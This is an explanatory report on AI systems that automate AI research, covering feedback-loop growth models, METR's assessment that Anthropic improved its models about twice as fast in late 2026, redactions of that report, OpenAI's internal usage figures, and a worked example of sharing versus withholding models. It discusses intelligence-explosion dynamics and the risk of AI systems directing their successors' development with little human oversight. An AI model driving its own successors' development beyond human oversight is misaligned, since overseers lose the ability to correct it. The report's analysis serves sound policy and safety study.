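# Whether AI systems that automate AI research can be shared without spreading faster AI development

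## What is shared when an AI system can do AI research

AI research automation is the use of AI systems to do AI research and engineering, from writing training code to choosing and running experiments. Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable models, now do much of their own work this way.

A company whose new model speeds up its own researchers can keep the model for its own staff (internal deployment), sell access to it, sell a version that gives less help with research, or publish it for anyone to download. Some outside users will be AI developers, who will also use the model to build their next systems sooner, so a wide release speeds up AI development in more places. If the company keeps the model to itself while nobody else has anything comparable, only it can use such a model to build better ones, and it may get ahead of its competitors and of the governments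 and outside researchers who might otherwise keep it in check.

A mild form of this situation already exists. Toner, Beers and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Builds AI*, report on a workshop that Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) held in July 2025. They found that frontier developers often put new models to work on their own research before releasing them. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026), in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025 and asked what companies would do with models that could contribute meaningfully to frontier AI development. Of the 20 who gave a clear answer, half expected companies to keep such models internal and a fifth expected public release. The rest thought it would depend on the company or on governments. (The abstract has a higher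 count, 17 of 25, for the looser expectation that companies or governments will increasingly reserve such systems for internal use.)

The reasons researchers gave are probably more informative than how many gave them, since only 25 of the 182 invited took part and the sample was not random. In 12 interviews, the argument for secrecy was that selling the model helps rivals catch up. In 10, it was that computing power is scarce, and chips used to serve customers are not available for research. An argument for selling the model, also raised in 10 interviews, was that developers need to show revenue to the investors who fund them.

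### How much of the research the AI system does

At the low end of the range, an AI system helps people write code. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, reports in *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) that its staff wrote code by hand until 2023 and then used chatbots for short pieces of it. The Cornell computer scientist John Thickstun notes in the Los Angeles Times' *Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?* that people have for years used one generation of models to write code for the next.

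With more automation, the AI system leads a task and a person supervises. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains a scale from the research organisation Epoch AI that runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (no human involvement). At AL3 the system does large parts of a task under close direction. At AL4 it completes most of a task from a high-level instruction. At AL5 it would find a problem, decide what to do about it, build and test a solution, and put it into use on its own. In August 2026, Anthropic placed 26 percent of its AI research and development at AL4 and none at AL5.

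The most automated system would run a full research cycle without people, and no developer has disclosed one. In *Recursive Self-Improvement and Automated AI Research and Development*, a RAND paper from October 2026, Sarma, Steratore and colleagues found no disclosed system that sets its own research agenda or designs its own successors. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) likewise reports in its *Technical primer*, from November 2026, that people still set the priorities and judge which results to pursue.

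Judgement is most of what separates the middle of the range from the end. Toner and colleagues rank research work from engineering at the bottom, through running experiments and coming up with ideas, to strategy and leadership at the top. They knew of no benchmarks for the top two levels, so outsiders might see little sign of progress there until shortly before full automation. Fifteen of the researchers whom Field and colleagues interviewed made a similar distinction between having research ideas and carrying them out. Two of them thought the hard part was telling good ideas from bad ones, since a model can generate ideas in bulk. This distinction matters when deciding whether to share a model, because the recipient of one that is strong only at the lower levels must still supply the ideas.

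The usual label, "recursive self-improvement", blurs these distinctions because some companies apply it to any AI contribution to the next model and others only to fully autonomous development. Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron* (2026), an essay by an OpenAI employee writing in a personal capacity, objects to this blurring. It describes using AI to improve AI as a long-standing practice and warns only against letting AI systems control the development of their successors with little or no practical human oversight.

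### The feedback loop and its condition

*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) describes the feedback loop that makes this capability unusual. A better model takes over more research tasks and does them faster, which gives the developer the equivalent of a larger research staff. This leads to software improvements, such as better algorithms, better training data, or code that trains and runs models with less computing power. Those improvements produce a more capable or cheaper model, which the developer can use for research almost immediately. Hardware improvements feed back much more slowly because they require building factories.

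Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI's computers could run AI models equivalent to 20 million human researchers, give or take a factor of ten. They divide the roughly 10 trillion tokens (word fragments) those computers can generate each day by the roughly 500,000 tokens a model uses on a task that takes a human researcher a working day. The estimate assumes that models match human experts at today's running costs.

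A loop of this kind does not by itself make progress accelerate, because research gets harder as people use up the easy ideas. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025) state in *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* that progress accelerates only if each doubling of cumulative research input more than doubles software efficiency. Cumulative input is all the research effort to date, so 200 people working for a year add twice as much to it as 100 people do.

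Suppose, for example, that 200 units of accumulated input yield 20 units of output, and a tenth of that output, 2 units, goes back in as new input. Input is then growing by 1 percent. If output has doubled to 40 by the time input reaches 400, a tenth of it is 4 units, and input still grows by 1 percent. If output has reached 50, the growth rate has risen to 1.25 percent. If it has reached only 30, the rate has fallen to 0.75 percent and the loop is weakening.

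Researchers write *r* for the number of times output doubles when cumulative input doubles. Chan and colleagues derive the threshold from a standard model in the economics of innovation. Let *A* be software quality and *E* the effective amount of research labour:

dA/dt = A^(1−β) · E^λ

Here λ measures how much extra labour helps, and β measures how quickly new ideas get harder to find. Once AI systems do all the research, *E* rises in proportion to *A*, and the growth rate of *A* becomes proportional to A^(λ−β). This rate increases over time only if λ is larger than β, meaning r = λ/β is above 1.

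Chan and colleagues take their values of *r* from Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, whose central estimates for three subfields of AI research range from 1.2 to 1.9. With the average values of λ and β, each doubling of software quality takes about 76 percent as long as the one before. If the first takes 4.5 months, nine doublings take about 17 months, and by then progress is more than ten times as fast as at the start.

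This result is startling, but its inputs are uncertain. In two of the three subfields, the 90 percent interval extends below 1. The data also come from years when computing power grew quickly, so some of the gains attributed to software may have come from more chips. Some biases run in the other direction; for example, most estimates leave out improvements made after a model's main training run. In what they label a rough research note, Davidson and colleagues estimate a roughly 50 percent chance that the software loop alone sustains acceleration.

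Other work makes the condition harder to meet. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), gains in efficiency and gains in capability must each outrun diminishing returns. For capability, this means the share of tasks that only humans can do must shrink fast enough. The weaker of the two effects determines the pace. Whitfill and Cheryl Wu, in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), show that much also depends on whether research labour can substitute for experiment compute, the computing power that developers use to test ideas.

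Exclusive access to an AI system that can do AI research matters most when *r* is above 1, because the loop then accelerates. Suppose two developers follow the formula above with equal resources, and one is somewhat ahead. If *r* is above 1, the leader grows faster because its *A* is larger, and the ratio between them grows for as long as *r* stays above 1. If *r* is exactly 1, the ratio stays the same, and if *r* is below 1, it shrinks. Exclusive access still matters when *r* is 1 or lower, since a developer whose research goes twice as fast has a real advantage even if the speedup never compounds.

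Experts disagree about how automating AI research would affect progress. Some participants in the CSET workshop expected automation to compound, from a productivity boost of perhaps 20 percent to tenfold and far beyond. Another view is that the automation happens, but the extra research yields too little and capabilities level off early. Others invoked Amdahl's law, the rule from computer science that when some parts of a process speed up, the slowest remaining part limits the overall speed. Here, that part would be whatever AI systems cannot do. A fourth possibility is that people keep finding new kinds of work that progress requires and only humans can do, in which case progress could be very fast with humans still central to it.

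Toner and colleagues doubt that new data will settle the matter, because each camp can explain unwelcome evidence in a way that fits its view. When models in 2025 struggled to use a mouse and keyboard, sceptics could attribute this to a limit on general intelligence, and their opponents to poor software tools. When models automate more tasks, sceptics can reply that those tasks were the ones that are easy to specify and check.

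The interviewees were similarly split, partly by employer. Researchers at frontier companies mostly saw a clear path to automated AI research, while academics more often named obstacles that would take a conceptual breakthrough to overcome. Sixteen of the 25 interviews contain technical doubts about explosive growth, but only two participants clearly dismissed the possibility of recursive self-improvement. Neither group is neutral. Company researchers see the internal evidence first, but people who already expect AI research to be automated are more likely to take those jobs, and their employers need to impress investors.

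All these opinions date from the summer of 2025. Since then METR, a nonprofit that measures AI capabilities, has found that Anthropic was likely improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast in October 2026 as in the period to October 2025. This is strong evidence of faster progress but much weaker evidence about *r*, because Anthropic's spending on computing power was also growing quickly, as critics cited by Hyperdimensional pointed out.

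### What a developer can hand over

"Sharing the model" can mean several things, and they differ in how far the developer can take them back. From the most to the least reversible:

1. Results only. The developer runs the model and passes on what comes out, such as a mathematical proof or a fix for a software flaw. A published result stays public, but the developer can stop whenever it likes and the recipient has no means of producing the next one.
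2. Hosted access with limits. Outsiders send requests to the developer's servers, and the model refuses or weakens its help with AI research. The developer can monitor the use, tighten the limits or close an account.
3. Full hosted access. The servers and the monitoring are the same, but the research help is complete. Closing the account ends future help. The recipient keeps the code and experimental findings it has already gained, and perhaps also a model of its own that it trained on the outputs, a technique called distillation.
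4. Downloadable weights. The developer publishes the model's trained parameters, and anyone with the hardware can run and alter them. It cannot recall the copies.
5. The know-how behind the speedup. This covers training methods, the software around the model, and ways of organising and checking large numbers of AI agents.

Ranking know-how last is a judgement call, because neither know-how nor model weights can be taken back once shared. But weights become outdated as newer models surpass them, while the recipient can still use a better method on the next models it trains.

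Anthropic treats its know-how as an asset separate from Claude. It sells access to Claude, but when METR assessed the company's research speed, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the stated aim was to remove confidential information that "could accelerate other AI developers". As a result, outsiders cannot check much of the reasoning behind METR's conclusions. In three of the interviews by Field and colleagues, researchers doubted that companies could keep such secrets, given staff who change jobs, espionage, and rivals who make the same discoveries on their own.

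A developer can also mix these forms. One interviewee expected companies to train a large model, never release it, and sell cheaper models distilled from it. Customers would get real help with their research, but the developer would keep the better model for itself.

### Frontier pace and the spread of acceleration

Frontier pace is easy to confuse with the spread of acceleration. Frontier pace is how fast the most advanced developer improves its systems, while the spread of acceleration is how many developers' work AI speeds up, and by how much for each.

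Suppose developer A is ahead of developer B, and each would improve its systems at a pace of 1 without AI help. A has a model that doubles A's pace. The figures are invented, and each line after the first changes one thing about that starting point.

| Situation | Pace of A | Pace of B |
|---|---|---|
| A keeps the model to itself | 2 | 1 |
| A gives B access | 2 | 1.5 |
| A builds a better model and keeps that too | 3 | 1 |
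| A cuts back its own use and shares nothing | 1.5 | 1 |

If A gives B access to its model, B's research speeds up but the frontier moves no faster than before. The frontier does move faster when A builds a better model, even if A keeps it and nobody else gains. So withholding models from competitors does not, by itself, slow the leader down. Someone mainly worried that AI capabilities are outrunning society's ability to adapt would look first at A's column. Someone who fears that one company will end up far ahead of everyone else would look at the gap between the columns, which narrows when B gets access.

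In practice, the two quantities affect each other. A can use customers' payments to buy more chips, which raises frontier pace, but serving those customers uses chips that could have run research, which lowers it. A may also speed up if B comes close. If B overtakes A, B's pace becomes the frontier pace. The table holds for the moment of the decision and becomes less reliable further into the future.

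### How this differs from help with hacking or weapons

Developers already guard some capabilities, chiefly help with breaking into computer systems and making biological weapons. Help with AI research can lead to the same harms indirectly, by producing a later model with those capabilities. Chan and colleagues and AISI both warn that automated research could bring forward dangerous cyber and biological capabilities and leave less time to prepare defences. In 18 of the 25 interviews, researchers described the automation of AI research as amplifying all the other risks from AI.

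Some participants in the CSET workshop thought it self-evident that a system able to do AI research would be good at most other things. Others expected a lag, because skill in a field like biology may require data and slow physical experiments that a company's AI research does not supply. Hacking is closer to AI research, since both are largely digital work with code.

The delay makes dangerous use hard to recognise. Security work has this problem to a degree, because defenders and attackers look for the same flaws, but a request to break into a particular company's network reveals something about its purpose. The tasks that Toner and colleagues list for research engineers reveal very little: fixing bugs, making code more efficient, collecting datasets and keeping an experiment from crashing. A hospital training a model to read scans needs all of them, and so does a company trying to overtake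 the leading AI developers. The two will often word their requests the same way, so a developer that wants to tell them apart has to look at who is asking, how much computing power they have and what they are building.

Withholding AI research help can also concentrate power. A company that refuses this help to others keeps using it, and if *r* is above 1 its lead grows. By contrast, a company gains no growing advantage by refusing to explain how to make a pathogen more dangerous. Participants in six interviews raised this concentration of power as a danger in its own right, and one former frontier-lab researcher feared that the first company to automate AI research would gain permanent control over the technology's future. Chan and colleagues, whose paper is mostly about the hazards of rapid progress, also acknowledge that the diffusion of capabilities could help preserve checks on power.

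## What developers gained by keeping such models to themselves: Anthropic and OpenAI in 2026

For most of 2026, outsiders learned about AI speeding up AI research from the companies doing that research. As late as October, *A New Report Sheds Light on the Secretive Race* (Perrigo, 2026) presented an account of how OpenAI and Anthropic were working towards self-improving AI as "a rare look". METR's assessment of Anthropic followed on 5 November and is the best evidence so far of what a frontier developer gains by using its own models in its research, though it covers only one company. For OpenAI, the public evidence is mainly the company's usage figures and a remark by the head of one of its products.

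A developer benefits from using an AI system in its research even if others can use it too, and benefits more if its competitors have nothing as good. By sharing the system, it would lose only that extra benefit. METR estimated the total change in Anthropic's pace and did not estimate the extra benefit separately.

### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), a summary of the assessment, reports that the work took about two and a half full-time people and included about fifteen staff interviews. Anthropic did not pay METR but provided free use of its models, which METR used mostly to analyse data.

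The newsletter thezvi reproduces METR's list of what it could see. The list includes benchmark scores for unreleased models, past gains in algorithmic efficiency, headcounts, the computing power used for training, staff surveys, counts of lines of code, and spending on AI agents (models that carry out long tasks with little supervision). METR also saw internal analyses of questions Anthropic had not settled. Anthropic held back a few items as too sensitive, and the interviews excluded some topics.

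Two Anthropic researchers collected data for METR, ran analyses and commented on its work. METR believed that nobody at the company knew more than these two about measuring this kind of acceleration. METR had unusually deep access, but some of its data about the company came from the company's own employees.

METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast in October 2026 as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The estimate covers only well-specified tasks, which have a clear goal and a checkable result. METR called it highly uncertain and would not have been surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times. The METR team disagreed to some extent. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) attributes the judgement to most of the staff who worked on the assessment.

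The team had not expected this result. *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, uncutnews.ch's German translation of the report's opening, explains that research has diminishing returns and depends on growing computing power, so a clear acceleration would probably require a remarkable increase in something else. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had also guessed low, expecting a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year, according to thezvi.

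### The benchmark estimate

AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, combines a model's results on many benchmarks into one score. Plotting each model's score against its date gives a line whose slope is the rate of progress. METR estimated that the rate since October 2025 has been 1.9 times the earlier rate (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* quotes METR's summary that Anthropic seems to have made as much progress on benchmarks in the past year as between October 2023 and October 2025.

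In *dprkay's Shortform* (2026), the LessWrong user dprkay reads the recent trend on METR's chart as 29 points a year, which would put the earlier trend at about 15. Comparing the two trends assumes that a point represents the same amount of progress everywhere on the scale. Their ratio is too high if points are easier to gain near the top, and too low if they are harder to gain there.

The confidence interval reflects the scatter of the scores under one method of analysis. When METR tried other methods, its estimates ranged from 1.1 to 2.9. At 1.1 there is hardly any acceleration to explain, so the choice of method is a stronger reason for doubt than statistical noise.

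One such choice is which models to count. Anthropic had already published an estimate of 1.7 in the system card for Claude Haiku 5.5, the company's account of that model's abilities and risks. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR attributes its higher figure to including newer models that Anthropic had not yet released. As thezvi notes, someone looking only at public models could still argue that Claude Mythos, an especially capable model, was a one-time jump and that the rate of progress was otherwise unchanged.

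A jump puts the developer further ahead but leaves its pace unchanged, while a steeper trend means it keeps gaining more each month than it used to. When dprkay replotted the data with the help of a Claude model, a jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times as steep as before fitted quite well. This is an amateur reanalysis of a published chart, but it suggests that 1.9 may somewhat overestimate the lasting change in pace.

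When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, which would make the acceleration look larger than it was. It also suggested that Anthropic may instead tune its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do, which would distort a comparison that includes their scores. METR also listed an unusually slow period from 2023 to 2025 among the reasons its main estimate could be too high, which fits the first explanation.

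The gap between 1.9 and 1.4 may reflect the benefit of having models that nobody else has, but it is weak evidence for that.

 METR had access only to Anthropic's internal data, so Anthropic's trend includes unreleased models while the trends of other developers presumably do not.

Benchmarks also favour work that can be marked right or wrong, which is not true of much research. METR cites this as another reason its estimate may be too high, and adds that top models are running out of room to improve on Anthropic's benchmarks. But METR also saw signs that AECI has sometimes understated growth in real-world effects.

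In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses OpenAI's and Google's data on their internal AI use to argue that benchmarks badly overstate what models can do in practice. For example, the length of real research task that OpenAI's models complete 80 percent of the time grew far more slowly from June to October than forecasts based on benchmarks implied. This does not directly contradict METR, since a company can speed up by giving agents a great many short tasks, but it makes AECI a doubtful guide to how close Anthropic is to research without people. Naam uses little Anthropic data because, he complains, the company has released none as detailed.

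### How much of the speedup comes from AI

Critics doubted that AI explained the faster progress because Anthropic's computing power was growing throughout this period. METR is confident that the acceleration did not come from faster growth in training compute, the computing power used to train models. Steady growth in training compute can keep progress going at its old pace, but something else must explain the acceleration. However, METR expressed this confidence only about training compute, and developers also use chips to run experiments and agents. More computing power for either could speed up their research.

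METR guesses that AI accounts for most of the current acceleration, perhaps about 80 percent, but calls this figure substantially uncertain. METR based the estimate on the finding about training compute, on what staff reported, and on evidence Anthropic did not allow it to publish. METR also thinks other causes played a large part in late 2025, when the acceleration began.

A calculation converts the guess into an effect on pace. Suppose Anthropic's old pace was 1 and its new pace is 2, the central case. If AI accounts for 80 percent of the increase, Anthropic's pace without it would be 1.2, so AI multiplies the pace by about 1.7. With the same share, the multiplier would be about 1.2 if the new pace is 1.3, and about 2.1 if it is 3. These figures exclude any help AI was already giving before October 2025.

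The R&D Automation Index, Anthropic's own measure of how much research its models do, points to a similar timeline. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic said that the share of work at AL4, where Claude leads, had risen from under 1 percent in February to 26 percent in August. If Claude led almost none of the work in February, it is easier to see why METR looks for other causes in late 2025, although a model can speed people up without leading their work. Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings, which it acknowledges is a weakness. The index also measures who leads the work, not how fast it goes.

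People still direct most of the research. Staff told METR that AI speeds it up mainly by assisting them. METR found that models working alone could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training, but researchers described "signs of life" that might lead to such contributions soon.

### How far ahead the unreleased models were

Over about six months, Anthropic finished training three models that it had not released by the time of the assessment. METR calls them Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4. Anthropic completed the training runs in July, August to September, and September to October 2026, so the finished models could not have helped with research in the winter or spring. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* describes these models as being behind the acceleration, which is implausible for most of the year. The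 models raised METR's estimate because they scored well, which is evidence that Anthropic's research had already sped up.

The unreleased models' lead over the public ones may also have been small in some cases. Model 2 and an early version of Model 3 have the same dates on METR's chart as models that Anthropic released, and dprkay thinks they are different versions of the same underlying models. The unreleased versions score 1.6 to 1.7 points higher, about three weeks of progress at the recent rate.

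How much a company uses a model matters, as well as how good the model is. The forecaster Peter Wildeford, quoted by thezvi, loosely estimates that AI companies run their models with about 10,000 times as much computing power as members of the public. A company can therefore do much more than its customers with the same model.

### Why METR discounts the twelvefold productivity gain

Anthropic staff who used the most capable internal model reported being, on average, about 12 times as productive as they would have been without AI. According to The Indian Express, this was double the figure staff gave a few months earlier, when they were using Claude Mythos 5. If these figures described the whole company, a twofold overall speedup would look far too low.

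METR treats these staff estimates as very weak evidence. They come from informal polls on Slack, the company's messaging system, and staff put little effort into their answers. An individual's productivity also differs from the pace of the company. Suppose half of the work behind a new model goes 12 times as fast, while the other half, such as waiting for training runs to finish, takes as long as before. The whole project goes only about 1.85 times as fast. Even if the faster half took no time, the project would go only twice as fast.

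Staff may also be using AI for jobs they would otherwise have skipped. An engineer who builds an elaborate chart in ten minutes instead of two hours is 12 times as fast at making charts, but might never have spent two hours on one.

In its review of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, METR had already criticised the company's use of staff surveys. It objected to the sample size, the survey's framing and the coarse answer options, and noted that Anthropic had counted one missing response as negative. It also cited its own earlier research on how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such questions. METR agreed that the model, Claude Opus 4.6, posed very little risk of catastrophe through automated research, but did not think Anthropic's evidence established this.

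The November assessment still relied partly on staff reports. METR judged the interviews and surveys consistent with AI doubling the company's pace, which is a much weaker claim than saying they measured a doubling. The rise from the earlier poll to the later one may be more informative than either number, if similar people answered a similar question.

### Whether the acceleration will continue

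METR looked for bottlenecks in algorithms, data, training compute and experiment compute, and found no evidence of a significant one that would stop further progress in the next 12 months. But its understanding of these possible bottlenecks changed several times as Anthropic supplied more detail, and it is not confident in its current view. METR sees a significant risk that better models will lead to still faster acceleration.

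Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, goes further, writing that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, within a year. METR's main estimate compares one rate of progress before October 2025 with one rate after it, so a company that had permanently doubled its pace would produce the same result as one on its way to quadrupling it. METR did see evidence that some growth rates had recently risen further, which favours compounding, but the published part of the assessment is not enough to settle whether the acceleration compounds.

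### Anthropic's earlier statements about a factor of two

In its public risk report of August 2026, Anthropic acknowledged a significant speedup from AI, "but not yet by a factor of 2". METR also read a private version. According to Brinsa, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below 2 in that version, which it thought was more likely too high than too low. It then added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall".

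METR calculated from figures in the private version that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97. It suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than the public wording, "less than two". The public wording matched Anthropic's central estimate but left out how close that estimate was to 2 and how unsure the company was. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* quotes METR's overall verdict that the public report "understates the level of acceleration that was occurring".

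The number 2 matters because it appears in Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules for managing the risks of its models. Cotra explains that the policy's threshold for dramatic acceleration is met if Anthropic observes or expects progress twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI was contributing much to research, and if it is plausible that automated research is the cause, rather than growth in computing power or other inputs.

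In early November, Anthropic said in its S-1, the document a US company files before selling shares to the public, that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Cotra thinks it already has. She works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the unredacted version.

Her conclusion is reasonable but not certain. METR's benchmark estimate is 1.9, and its interval extends well above and below 2. METR also used a different baseline from the policy. If Anthropic's fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much was higher than its rate from March 2024 to October 2025, the ratio under the policy would be lower than METR's. But the policy also counts acceleration that Anthropic expects, which makes the threshold easier to reach, and it requires only a plausible link to AI.

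METR made a similar judgement about Anthropic's earlier models. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risks from the models of 15 July were low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

Anthropic plans to publish its own analysis of how fast it is progressing internally and where it stands under its Responsible Scaling Policy. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder who leads much of the company's safety work, promised the report in a statement on 5 November and said it would come in the following weeks, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). The company was also preparing to sell shares to the public that month, which gave it mixed incentives, because faster research may attract investors but crossing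 a safety threshold may worry them.

### OpenAI's usage figures and the Astra remark

In early September 2026, OpenAI said it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", its term for a system that can do a well-defined research task that would take a skilled researcher a few days, while a person sets the direction and steers it as needed. *Living One Model Ahead* (Liberty, 2026), a newsletter essay, lists some of the figures in OpenAI's announcement. By mid-August, the research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. The median researcher used more than $600 of AI a day at the prices outside customers pay. Active experimenters were each running more experiments than at any time since OpenAI began tracking this in January 2025.

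At $600 a day, the cost per researcher is about $150,000 over 250 working days. Other well-funded developers could afford this, so price alone would not stop them from using the same model as heavily where it is on sale.

Liberty points out that 3.1 agent-workdays per human workday does not mean research is moving 3.1 times as fast. Agent-workdays measure effort, and some of that effort will go into ideas that fail or into work that people have to redo. The number of experiments is closer to a measure of output, but it also rises when a company gives its researchers more chips.

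OpenAI can count agents and experiments in its own records, so this kind of self-report is good evidence that use has grown. But it is poor evidence of how much faster the company now improves its models, because nobody knows how fast it would improve them without agents. OpenAI also chooses which figures to release, and it benefits when customers and investors believe its models can do research.

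Some self-reports include a baseline for comparison. OpenAI tested code that its coding agent, Codex, wrote with GPT-6 Astra for OpenAI's Jalapeño chip. On parts of OpenAI's GPT-OSS models, this code ran 1.5 to 1.8 times as fast as existing code by human experts. The baseline is clear, although OpenAI chose which parts to test, and code for one chip is a small piece of AI research.

On 5 September, two days after OpenAI began releasing Astra, Thibault Sottiaux, who leads Codex, wrote that the model "was probably our biggest competitive advantage while it wasn't generally available". He added that productivity had jumped so much that OpenAI would ship some products planned for mid-2027 at DevDay, its developer conference. That brought those plans forward by about six months.

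Sottiaux had an incentive to praise a model his company had just put on sale. But he also admitted that OpenAI had benefited from customers not having it, which makes his remark more credible because he had less obvious reason to advertise that. The remark is weaker evidence about AI research, because he was talking about product plans, and it doesn't show that OpenAI's next model arrived any sooner. A proposed ban on developers using unreleased models in their own research would remove this kind of head start.

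Releasing Astra let competitors catch up with OpenAI only briefly, if at all. On 8 September, OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous open problem in mathematics. It credited a next-generation model "significantly more capable than GPT-6 Astra", working as about 10,000 agents at once. Liberty cautions that Astra may not have helped to build this model, since the timing may not fit, and notes a dispute over how OpenAI reached the result. Even so, OpenAI was already using a better model when competitors were only starting to get Astra. Whether such a lead grows depends on whether it compounds faster than the capability spreads.

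Liberty also argues that a company has to learn how to use a good model. Boris Cherny, who created Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code, says the company runs hundreds of agents a day, and sometimes thousands, on maintenance that used to need dozens or hundreds of engineers. A competitor with the same model but no experience managing so many agents would get less from it, and might even get less than a company with a slightly weaker model and better working methods.

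### What Anthropic withheld, and why

METR submitted a report of about 100 pages to Anthropic, which had the right to remove any non-public information. METR kept the right to disclose that Anthropic had removed material and to say whether its findings depended on that material. The findings did depend on it, and the public version lacks most of METR's best evidence, including key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts.

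As a result, the published case relies heavily on AECI, while METR based its judgement on other evidence too. thezvi infers that the full case is stronger than the published one. This may be true, but METR wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that neither its researchers nor Anthropic's were sure how to fit it together.

McCandlish accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. He defended them by arguing that the details are commercially sensitive and that publishing them "risks handing out a roadmap for others to go faster". He argued that faster progress elsewhere would worsen the risks that worry METR. He believed that Anthropic had made the right call but said the company was still weighing the pros and cons.

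His argument is about the spread of faster AI development. The redactions may stop other developers from speeding up, but they do not slow Anthropic, which can still use everything it removed from the report. His commercial and safety reasons both favour withholding these details, so outsiders cannot tell from the redactions which reason mattered more.

The safety reason for withholding information is probably stronger for some details than for others. A description of a new training method could help a competitor directly. An estimate of how quickly algorithms have improved would help less, although it might show where to look. Outsiders cannot judge whether Anthropic removed the right information, because they cannot see what it removed.

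Head Topics' *Why a new report on Anthropic automating AI development is alarming researchers* raises the main objection, that the redactions leave it unclear how much the public knows about the pace and risks of AI development. METR largely agrees, writing that the public has to rely on METR's judgement far more than would be ideal when the stakes are so high. The problem is worst for the 80 percent guess and the finding about bottlenecks, because readers have almost nothing with which to test them. Readers can at least dispute the AECI trend by redrawing the chart, as dprkay did.

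Trust in METR therefore matters a great deal, and METR disclosed several facts that bear on it. One member of the team had discussed a job with Anthropic and declined an offer, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed their work. METR also acknowledged that companies could deny it future access if it criticised redactions. Midway through the assessment, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divides its computing power between improving capabilities and safety, before METR had reached a conclusion.

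thezvi endorses a suggestion by the journalist Kelsey Piper that Congress subpoena Anthropic, and thinks that legislators should ask for the full report. If Congress kept the contents confidential, people outside both organisations could examine METR's reasoning without giving Anthropic's methods to its competitors.

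## What a second developer would gain from the same model: a worked example

METR's assessment leaves open how much of Anthropic's advantage would disappear if a competitor had the same AI models. A simple formula from economics can show what the answer depends on, though it cannot settle the question.

### The formula and its inputs

AI research needs labour, to think of experiments, write code and interpret results. It also needs chips to run the experiments. The formula combines the two:

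P = L^a · K^(1−a)

*P* is a developer's pace of progress, where 1 is its pace before AI helped. *L* is research labour, counting both people and AI systems, and *K* is experiment compute. Both are multiples of what the developer started with, so each begins at 1. The weight *a*, between 0 and 1, sets how much labour matters relative to compute. With equal weights, *a* is 0.5 and the formula becomes P = √(L · K).

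The inputs here are round numbers chosen to keep the arithmetic easy, and none is an estimate for a real company. The leader starts four months ahead of the follower. Both begin with the same labour and experiment compute, and *K* stays at 1 for both throughout the year. The leader then builds an AI model that multiplies its research labour by 10.

Ten times as much labour raises the leader's pace to only √10, or about 3.16, times the old pace, because that labour has to share the same chips.

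A month of progress here means what either developer would have achieved in a month at the old pace. After *t* months, the lead is:

lead = 4 + t · (P of the leader − P of the follower)

If the leader keeps the model to itself, the follower's pace stays at 1. After twelve months the lead is 4 + 12 × 2.16, or about 30 months of progress. If the follower gets the model but can afford only enough use to multiply its labour by 4, its pace is 2 and the lead is about 18 months. If both multiply their labour by 10, the lead stays at 4 months.

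### When labour is a poor substitute for chips

The formula so far assumes that extra labour always helps, however few chips there are. Economists describe how easily one input can replace another with the elasticity of substitution, written σ. If chips become 1 percent cheaper relative to wages, a developer that minimises its costs raises its ratio of compute to labour by σ percent. The formula above has σ equal to 1. The general version is:

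P = [a · L^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−a) · K^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

With equal weights and σ at 0.5, this simplifies to P = 2 / (1/L + 1/K). Multiplying labour by 10 now raises the pace only 1.82 times, and multiplying it by 4 raises it 1.6 times. Without more chips, the developer's pace stays below double its starting level, however much labour it adds.

| Follower's labour gain | Lead after 12 months, σ = 1 | Lead after 12 months, σ = 0.5 |
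|---|---|---|
| None, because the leader keeps the model | 30 | 14 |
| 4 times | 18 | 7 |
| 10 times, the same as the leader | 4 | 4 |

When chips are the bottleneck, exclusive access is worth less and partial access is nearly as good as full access. A follower that gets only the fourfold gain moves at 88 percent of the leader's pace if σ is 0.5, but at 63 percent if σ is 1.

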